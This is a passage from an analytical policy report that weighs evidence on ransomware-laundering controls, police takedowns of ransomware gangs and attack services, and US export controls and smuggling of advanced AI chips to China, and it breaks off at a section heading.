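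Sanctioned entities received 694% more cryptocurrency in 2025 than in 2024, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Fortune (Garcia, 2026). This is weaker evidence that sanctions failed than it seems, because when a government sanctions a large network, the money already flowing through it starts to count toward the total. PISM gives this as one reason for the high totals in 2025.

Chainalysis reports one case where enforcement seems to have reduced the ransom money going to exchanges that don't verify customers. In September 2024 OFAC sanctioned Cryptex, an exchange operating in Russia, and German police seized 47 Russian-language exchanges without customer checks. Ransom money going to such exchanges fell from October, though total ransom payments were also falling, which could explain part of the drop. A related action, also in September, shows how quickly customers can move. After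 police seized the infrastructure of UAPS, a payment processor for shops selling stolen data, shops that had relied on it lost revenue while some established competitors gained.

### Tornado Cash

Mixers appeared shortly after Bitcoin and became important for laundering ransoms, according to *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025). Most early mixers had an operator who held the customers' coins, so police could arrest the operator and seize the servers.

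Tornado Cash, by contrast, consists mainly of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency and later withdraw it to another address, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals on the ledger, but not the link between them. Nobody holds the money for the users, and nobody can alter or switch off the core contracts.

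OFAC sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022. Over a quarter of its deposits had links to illicit activity, according to figures cited in *zkMixer* (2025), a paper proposing a mixer with controls against money laundering. The rest had no known link to crime, and users who wanted privacy for lawful reasons challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts were not the "property" of a foreign person or organisation, so OFAC had no authority to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

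The ruling matters for chokepoints because OFAC's powers depend on finding a person or property to act against. Prosecutors could charge the developers of the code, but the developers didn't directly control the contracts. An advisory on the Senate Banking Committee's website criticises proposed cryptocurrency legislation for leaving this "Tornado Cash loophole" open.

Chainalysis credits sanctions and police action with driving ransomware gangs away from mixers. *zkMixer* cites totals that offer some support for this, with illicit funds moving through mixers falling from $1.01 billion in 2022 to $504 million in 2023. But if the sanctions on Tornado Cash had been the main deterrent, gangs should have started to return to mixers when the Treasury lifted them. Yet TRM's 37% fall covers 2025, mostly after the sanctions were lifted. Perhaps gangs expected exchanges to keep rejecting coins from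 mixers, or found bridges more convenient. TRM has since seen money from Akira, one of the highest-earning gangs, pass through a bridge into Tornado Cash, which may be the start of a return.

### Hired launderers

A ransomware gang can avoid an exchange's customer checks by paying someone who already has accounts. In June 2026 police in several countries took down AudiA6, a laundering service that ransomware gangs allegedly used, and arrested two suspected administrators in Georgia. FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), which reproduces Europol's announcement, describes thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 sets of customer-check records linked to "money mules", people whose accounts are used to move criminal money.

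On paper, each of those accounts had a verified owner. If the €336 million that AudiA6 allegedly laundered were spread evenly across 6,000 accounts, each would have handled €56,000 over about four years, which might not look unusual. Customer checks confirm that a person exists but are much worse at showing whether somebody else is using the account. Chainalysis reports that some criminal services now use AI to get around identity checks, which could make false accounts cheaper.

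The exchanges' checks didn't keep the launderers out, but they produced records that helped the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to the criminal complaint, investigators could trace AudiA6's supposedly untraceable transactions directly through those records.

It's unclear how much of the money came from ransomware. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) reports about $390 million in deposits since 2021, of which only $19 million (5%) came directly from known illicit sources of all kinds. More illicit money arrived indirectly, perhaps because customers moved their coins several times before paying AudiA6 to launder them. Some of the other deposits may have had nothing to do with crime.

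AudiA6 was small compared with the Chinese-language networks that now sell laundering services on Telegram. In January 2026 Chainalysis estimated that these networks had handled about a fifth of illicit cryptocurrency funds over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). For 2025 it put their share at $16.1 billion of $82 billion. The networks find customers through "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that hold a payment until both sides have done what they promised.

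Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that since 2020 illicit money going to these networks had grown 7,325 times faster than illicit money going to centralised exchanges. The multiple is so large mostly because the networks had only a handful of active wallets a few years ago. Faster growth still makes sense, because exchanges can freeze a customer's funds and criminals will pay someone else to take that risk.

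Most of this money comes from other crimes, including online scams, and Chainalysis's estimate doesn't show how much is ransom. Even if every ransom Chainalysis traced in 2025 had gone through these networks, ransoms would have made up only about 5% of their business. Ransomware gangs can therefore buy from a market sustained by much larger crimes. The market also recovers quickly. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that vendors moved to other platforms after the United States sanctioned Huione, a Cambodian group that ran the best-known guarantee platform, and Telegram removed some of its channels.

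### What criminals still keep

Laundering fees give a rough idea of how much the controls cost criminals. Europol says AudiA6 charged between 3% and 10%, while the American complaint cites an advertisement for fees of up to 5%. Undercover agents lost about 6% in one test ($300 on $5,000) and 8% in another ($400 on $5,100). These transactions were small, and a gang laundering a million dollars might get a better rate.

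At those prices, a criminal who launders $1 million keeps between $900,000 and $970,000. Regulation doesn't account for the whole fee, since criminals would pay something to hide their tracks even if exchanges checked nobody. The fee also excludes losses from delays, frozen accounts and theft by launderers. No source gives a figure for these losses in ransomware cases.

Victims' refusal to pay probably costs the gangs more than laundering does. When the payment rate among Coveware's clients fell from 30% to 24%, income per attack would have dropped by a fifth if the average payment had stayed the same. A laundering fee of 5% would have to rise to 24% to have the same effect. In the earlier illustration of a payment ban, where an attack costs $20,000 and brings in $140,000 on average, a 10% fee still leaves the gang with $126,000 in revenue. The attack would remain profitable until laundering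 took about 86% of the ransom.

Exchange regulation seems mostly to have changed the route that ransom money takes. It has probably also raised the price of laundering, but the size of the increase is unknown because neither Europol nor the American prosecutors gave earlier fees for comparison. Launderers advertise on criminal forums, so researchers could collect their prices before and after each sanction or seizure. If prices rose after enforcement and stayed high, that would be better evidence that the controls cost criminals money than a fall in the use of one service.

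## Seizing servers, sites and funds

Payment bans, sanctions and exchange rules all depend on someone outside the gang refusing a payment or a customer. In a takedown, police act on the gang's own servers. They close its negotiation and leak sites, and may also copy its records, release the keys that unlock victims' files, and freeze any money they find.

A gang can rent new servers in days, so a takedown does lasting damage only if the gang also loses something harder to replace, such as its affiliates' trust or its leader's anonymity.

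### Twenty-nine interventions

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024), in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, used leak sites to study how gangs responded when authorities acted against them. Their data, from eCrime.ch, covered 12,250 victims named by 134 groups between February 2020 and March 2024. They then ran 670 web searches, pairing each group with each of five measures: arrests, sanctions, freezing cryptocurrency, releasing a decryption tool, and seizing leak-site servers. They found 36 actions and merged those from the same event, leaving 29 interventions.

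The study counted a group as stopped if it named no new victims after the intervention, as continuing if it did, and as rebranded if public reports linked it to a new name. In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or rebranded before the authorities acted.

| Intervention | Came too late | Group continued | Group stopped | Group rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
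| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and decryption tool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, decryption tool and arrest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Four of the five sanctions and four of the seven stand-alone arrests came too late. This is the most reliable finding, because it depends on little more than dates. Police usually need longer to identify a person than to find a server.

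Takedowns look more effective than the other measures. The group stopped after five of the eight timely interventions that included a takedown, compared with two of the nine that did not include one. But even if takedowns made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. By contrast, nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom the researchers interviewed expected seizing leak-site servers to be merely symbolic.

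Some of the successes are also doubtful. French and Ukrainian police arrested affiliates of the Egregor group on 10 February 2021, and authorities took down its site six days later. Egregor seems to be counted as a success for both arrests and takedowns. DarkSide, the group behind the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, is apparently counted as a takedown success. But Meurs and colleagues write that DarkSide may have closed its own site, and that it came back under another name.

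The paper's statistical test of whether interventions make groups stop is too easy to pass. It compares the seven stops in 17 cases with a baseline of zero, as if no group would have closed without police action. But ransomware groups often dissolve without it. The paper cites a Chainalysis estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020. If 30% of the targeted groups would have closed over the same period if left alone, seven or more stops in 17 cases would happen by chance 22% of the time.

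A fairer test would compare the targeted groups with similar groups that the police left alone. Meurs and colleagues also found that authorities were more likely to act against groups with many victims, especially large companies, so similar groups that were left alone would be hard to find.

The paper's abstract says that groups that carried on had fewer victims afterwards, but the fall in the average was not significant (p = 0.143), and some groups grew. Cl0p named 66 victims before the arrest of six people linked to it in June 2021, and 464 afterwards. Its count also rose, from 131 to 399, after authorities froze some of its cryptocurrency. The only significant change was in the share of victims from technology-intensive industries. The paper calls this a decrease, but its figures show the share rising in seven of nine cases.

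Comparing totals is also misleading when the periods before and after an intervention differ in length. Cl0p had almost three years to add victims after the arrests, but the data on LockBit end about two weeks after its takedown in February 2024. LockBit named 1,574 victims before the takedown and 19 afterwards, a fall of 99%. But its daily rate fell by 46%, from 2.7 victims in the roughly 250 days before the takedown (672 in total) to 1.5 in the 13 days after it.

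Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. This may be good advice, but their study didn't compare the two.

### LockBit

LockBit was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks worldwide in 2023, according to the UK government. On 20 February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA) revealed that it had infiltrated the gang's network. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* describes how officers took over the gang's leak site and the system affiliates used to build attacks, and obtained the source code. Police forces working with the NCA seized the servers of LockBit's data-stealing tool in three countries and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. They also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine.

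Before closing the leak site, the NCA redesigned it and used it for a week to post daily revelations about LockBit, including a list of its 194 affiliates. In May it named the group's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, who had been sure enough of his anonymity to offer $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him the same day.

These disclosures gave victims and criminals reasons to distrust LockBit. They showed that LockBit hadn't routinely deleted stolen data after victims paid, and that its decryption tools sometimes failed. They also showed that affiliates often made no money. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. LockBit had also publicly apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and claimed to have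 expelled the affiliate responsible, but he stayed and built another 127 attacks.

LockBit's leak site was back at a new address within days, but the gang had shrunk. By May the NCA counted 69 active affiliates, and LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Listings on the new site understated the decline because LockBit reposted old victims and claimed other gangs' attacks, so the 19 new victims in the Meurs data may be an overcount.

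Payments are a better measure, because a gang can't inflate them by reposting names. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by 79% in the second half of 2024, TechRepublic reports. Payments to all gangs fell by about 35% over the same months. LockBit kept 21% of its income, about two thirds less than the roughly 65% it would have kept if it had followed the market.

Some of the wider fall may have been unrelated to police action. CyberScoop quotes Chainalysis as saying that ransom payments had also slowed in the second half of each year since 2021, though less sharply, and that some other cryptocurrency crime also fell in late 2024. Neither pattern comes close to explaining one gang's 79% drop.

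The effect on ransomware as a whole is much less clear. If LockBit's attacks had fallen by 73% everywhere and no other gang had replaced them, attacks worldwide would have fallen by about 18%. Instead, CTIIC recorded a 15% rise in 2024. A new operation, RansomHub, appeared in February and took in affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV. It named more victims that year than any other group, according to Tech Monitor.

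Affiliates who moved may still have earned less than before. The Record reports that both the number of ransom payments and the total paid fell in 2024. Disruption from the takedown would have had this effect, but so would better backups and defences.

### Hive and ALPHV

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging such operations on four dimensions: severity, scope, longevity and reversibility, and signalling value. The framework, from RUSI and the research group Virtual Routes, separates effects on one gang from effects on the wider criminal market. Smeets and colleagues also warn against treating publicity as impact. They illustrate the framework with four cases, including Hive and LockBit, and it is also useful for comparing those two with ALPHV.

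The operations against Hive and ALPHV look similarly severe. Police took down Hive's site in January 2023 and ALPHV's in December 2023, and released decryption tools in both cases. The Hive operation also included arrests.

The effect lasted longer on Hive, which never named another victim on its leak site. ALPHV's site went up and down, but the gang named 64 more victims by early March 2024, so Meurs and colleagues classed it as continuing. ALPHV shut down around the time their data end. A notice on its site said that police had seized it, but some of the agencies denied involvement, according to Gizmodo's *A Lot of People Just Refused to Make Ransomware Payments in 2024*. Experts suspected an exit scam, in which operators disappear with money they owe their affiliates.

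Whether the police deserve credit for ALPHV's end is debatable. Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware* argues that some operations weaken gangs that later close. Once a gang's brand is damaged, its owners have less future income to protect and more reason to take the money and leave. But the owners of an undamaged gang might do the same after a large enough ransom. With one case and no comparison, either explanation is possible.

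The operation against Hive may have disrupted less than the gang's disappearance suggests. Hive's operators said they had sold their malware to another group, Hunters International, which emerged about nine months after the takedown. Meurs and colleagues judged the two groups to be separate and didn't count a rebrand. At least one person, Mikhail Matveev, was involved in both Hive and LockBit, and the FBI had wanted him for this since 2023, according to the security company S-RM (2025). Russian police arrested him in November 2024.

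LockBit's takedown stands out because the NCA spent a week telling affiliates that it knew who they were. Affiliates who were scared off might have given up ransomware or joined RansomHub. The NCA's figures show how many left LockBit, but not how many gave up ransomware. The agency has a list of all 194 affiliates, so it could in principle check whether they joined other gangs. That would be a better measure of how well the warnings worked than any count of LockBit's attacks.

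Takedowns can also help existing victims, whatever the gang does next. The NCA and its partners had obtained over 1,000 LockBit decryption keys by February 2024 and over 2,500 by May, or about one for every three of the 7,000 attacks that affiliates had built since June 2022. INTERPOL's *Counter Ransomware Interventions 2024* (2024) lists decryption among the strengths of police operations but notes that they may take a long time. A company attacked a year earlier has probably rebuilt its systems and has little use for a key.

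### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

Researchers have better data on another kind of online crime. Booters are websites that let customers, for a few dollars a month, flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 authorities seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in the first wave.

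The seized addresses redirected visitors to a page the researchers ran, so they could see how many customers still came. They combined this with estimates of traffic to other booters, DDoS attack counts from four separate sources, and chats on the booters' Telegram channels. They then compared weekly attack numbers with those expected from earlier trends and seasonal patterns. Nobody has comparable data for ransomware.

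| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Returned under a new address | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return, among those that did | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | Fell 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No significant change |

The booters that came back after the first wave drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old sites. But the number of attacks recovered. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new booters filled the gap. Measuring only the traffic to the seized brands would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

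LockBit's 79% loss of income is like those traffic figures because it covers only one brand. The total number of ransomware attacks corresponds to the number of DDoS attacks, and it also recovered or kept rising.

Even the six-week effect may be partly seasonal. DDoS attacks often become less frequent around Christmas, and two of the four data sources showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

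The results also bear on the advice to intervene often. The second wave came less than five months after the first and did much less, perhaps because the less committed operators had already quit. The remaining operators had also begun to adapt. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where the authorities could most easily reach them, fell from 88% to 69%. But the second wave was much smaller, so its weak effect doesn't prove that repeated takedowns stop working. Vu and colleagues suggest that dispersing the committed operators may take more waves.

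Ransomware gangs may recover more slowly than booters. A customer who loses $20 to a bad booter can try another, and about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites had tried at least two. An affiliate has to trust an operator with a share of ransoms that can reach millions of dollars, and that trust takes longer to rebuild. But ransomware's higher profits give operators more reason to rebuild.

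### Earlier botnet takedowns

The six-week limit has a precedent in takedowns of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, often to send spam or install other malware. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that most botnet takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when authorities seized equipment.

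Ife and colleagues studied three malware operations that authorities targeted in late 2015, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. Authorities redirected traffic away from the control servers of Dridex, the malware Evil Corp used for bank fraud. Dridex's network of download servers grew throughout the operation and kept growing until the end of February 2016. The operators may have been using servers the authorities hadn't found, or increased their activity in response.

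The other two operations, Dorkbot and Upatre, shrank sharply after authorities seized servers or arrested people. Dorkbot's activity had always been erratic, so its drop may be weak evidence. Upatre had spread mainly through email services, but within months moved to large numbers of automatically generated web addresses, many of them Russian. Three cases are too few to establish that seizing equipment works better than redirecting traffic, but they are consistent with the earlier spam research.

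### Getting ransoms back

Police can sometimes recover a ransom, particularly if the coins reach an exchange that will freeze them. Maastricht University in the Netherlands paid a ransom after Cl0p attacked it, and authorities later seized some of the gang's cryptocurrency. The university got back far more than it had paid, because the price of bitcoin had risen. American authorities also seized some of DarkSide's cryptocurrency after the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

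Neither recovery seems to have stopped the criminals. Meurs and colleagues found that Cl0p continued and that DarkSide had already changed its name before it lost the money. To make attacks unprofitable, police would have to recover most of the ransom money (about 86% in the earlier illustration of a payment ban), and gangs would have to expect this before attacking.

Recoveries compensate victims and encourage them to report payments quickly, while the coins can still be traced. They could also make victims more willing to pay, because a company that expects the police to get its ransom back has less reason to refuse. That risk is small as long as recoveries are rare.

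### More gangs, and smaller ones

After the operations against LockBit and ALPHV, ransomware actors split into more groups. Arete's *H1 2024 Crimeware Report* attributes this to police action. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that S-RM dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58 a year earlier. That is an increase of only 16%, though DLA Piper calls it an "explosion".

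Smaller groups may do less harm, perhaps because they lack the money and skills to write good malware. One new strain, VolkLocker, has flaws that let some victims unlock their files without paying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The NCA judged that the affiliates still using LockBit after the takedown were less sophisticated and did less damage. Criminals' income per claimed attack also fell in 2025.

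But the criminals behind a new brand may be experienced affiliates who bring their skills with them, and RansomHub outgrew every established gang in its first year. Attacks can also do victims just as much harm when they bring in less money.

S-RM found that fragmentation made outcomes less predictable and attackers harder to identify, which complicates sanctions checks. Participants in RUSI's workshop on sanctions had made similar complaints. But even LockBit, the biggest brand, broke its promises to some victims who paid. Fragmentation may have reduced gangs' reliability less than negotiators think, since nobody could check most of the old gangs' promises until the NCA infiltrated one of them.

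Smaller gangs are probably less harmful individually, but their total harm depends on how many attacks they carry out between them, and most counts of attacks have risen. Fragmentation also means that each takedown disrupts fewer attacks. LockBit carried out a quarter of the world's attacks, so one operation could disrupt a large part of the trade. Chainalysis cited a count of 85 groups for 2025. If those groups shared the attacks equally, police would need to take down about 21 of them to reach a quarter of attacks. Groups vary greatly in size, however, so a few good targets will remain.

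### Operation Endgame

Police can also target suppliers that many gangs share. Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign, goes after malware that criminals use to get into networks before a ransomware attack. In its latest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, Europol and nine countries took down the CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC malware networks, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). Such malware steals passwords, installs other malicious programs, or gives criminals remote control of a computer.

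Gootloader spread through ordinary websites that criminals had infected. Police removed it from 681 WordPress sites and took down 218 web addresses and 14 servers (Teige, 2026, *Denmark Hits a Ransomware Network*). All 14 servers were in the Netherlands, where police could easily reach them.

American authorities blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). FinCEN counted 1,476 ransomware incidents in 2024, so the known Gootloader cases are a small fraction of ransomware attacks. Gootloader may have been used in many more, because victims often don't find out how the attackers got in.

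As with sanctions on hosting companies, police can act against the supplier without knowing which gangs it serves. But INTERPOL expects criminals to quickly find new places to buy access when a service disappears.

Such pressure may also make criminals more suspicious of one another. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* describes growing paranoia among Russian-speaking ransomware operators, who are spreading out their operations to avoid surveillance by Western and Russian authorities. That could make them slower and less productive, but also harder to catch.

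It's too early to judge the November operation, but the price of network access is a fairly simple test. If Endgame has made access scarce, the price should rise above its early 2026 average of $439 and stay there for more than six weeks, the time booters and botnets typically took to recover.

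## Advanced chips as a chokepoint

Ransomware gangs can quickly replace seized servers, but an AI developer that loses its supply of advanced chips has far fewer options, because only a handful of companies can design or make these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to limit China's computing power. Its controls target the Chinese state and Chinese companies, not criminals who misuse existing models.

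### Why chips are easier to control than ransoms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated and outsiders can't quickly add capacity. These properties let a government find out who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it.

The market for advanced chips is very concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold chips with the combined processing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Nvidia alone expected $500 billion in orders for its two newest chip families in 2025 and 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still predicted a shortage, according to the think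 tank IFP. A buyer that Nvidia turns away is unlikely to find another supplier with chips to spare.

Advanced chips pass three of the four tests for a chokepoint. Developers can't train the largest models without them, few companies supply them, and those companies have to obey the American government. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. A ransomware gang, by contrast, can cash out through an exchange in a country that doesn't enforce the rules.

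The remaining test is whether the parties in control can tell harmful transactions from the rest. This is fairly easy before a sale, since the chip's performance is known and the buyer must be named. After the sale, chips are harder to trace than ransom payments, because Bitcoin's ledger records every transfer, while a chip can change hands several times without leaving a public record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American controls assume regulators can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but give them no way to do either.

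### American export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that from November 2023, exports to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China also needed a licence.

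In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the diffusion rule. It divided countries into tiers and capped chip imports for the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Each country in that tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A national cap limits how many chips smugglers can obtain through any one country, but it also limits lawful buyers.

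American allies and the chip industry objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS also warned that companies using certain Huawei chips risked breaking American export rules.

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for it, then relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

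In January 2026 the United States went further and opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the recipient must screen its remote users, and exports must not delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

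The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' branches abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also restricts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies and formally repeals the diffusion rule. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

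*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Earlier that month, the company had opened an investigation into Huang over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of smuggling chips to China. Huang lost his post but was back by 4 December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

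### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first used indictments and press investigations to add up chips that had reportedly gone missing on the way to legitimate users. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for 89% of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's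 sites, and nobody has established publicly where the remaining 50,000 went.

Epoch AI then had to guess what share of the smuggled chips had been detected. Its central assumption is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the reported chips really reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can measure directly.

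The second calculation starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. In 2024 The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock them. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and allowed for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the calculation based on missing chips.

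The table gives the earlier estimates as Epoch AI reports them. The estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
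| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese dealers on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

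Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the category includes ordinary servers.

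Nanos and colleagues found a similar mismatch for Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap may come from bookkeeping, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Server prices are better evidence. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is too much for most ordinary servers. Using both trade and private data, Nanos and colleagues conclude that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

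These figures show that some chips get past the controls, but the price of smuggled chips suggests that the controls still cost Chinese buyers a lot. Epoch AI reports that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a fixed budget buys a third to a half fewer chips. Ransomware gangs can get around the rules for much less, since the laundering service AudiA6 charged between 3% and 10%. However, part of the premium on chips may reflect the worldwide shortage rather than the controls.

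The premium may have grown since. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million.

### Third countries, front companies and a small regulator

Chip smugglers and ransomware gangs both route their business through countries where enforcement is weaker. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, in a case involving more than $300 million worth of servers that allegedly took a similar route with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) describes both cases and notes that investigators had to reconstruct the shipments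 months or years later.

Enforcement against chip smugglers, like sanctions on ransomware gangs, tends to come late. The delay has a different effect with chips because smuggled ones can keep working for years, so a conviction may punish the smuggler without reducing China's compute.

When governments closed Garantex, its business moved to an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. Smugglers may likewise respond to the new licensing rule by shipping through a sixth country. BIS can add countries to the list, but it has to notice the new route first. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls. Smugglers already have experience with routes through other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

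Chip suppliers have reacted to the crackdown much as payment firms reacted to "fear of OFAC". Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. A few suppliers can close a route quickly, but they may also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

Front companies are a problem in both fields. According to the Supermicro indictment, the company that bought the servers had nowhere to store or use so many. A careful seller might have noticed this, but prosecutors allege that people inside the seller were running the scheme. A duty to check customers does little to prevent fraud when the person checking is taking part in it.

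The government also depends on companies that profit from sales. Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). After Singapore detained the Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer asked the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed what was happening. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

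BIS has few people for this work. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes an April 2026 Bloomberg report on how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow American chip exports. The same officials have to approve lawful sales and catch illegal ones. BIS expected its January rule alone to bring in 100 more licence applications a year, each with claims about supply, testing and remote users for officials to check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bureau's limited resources make a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

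### Checking where chips are

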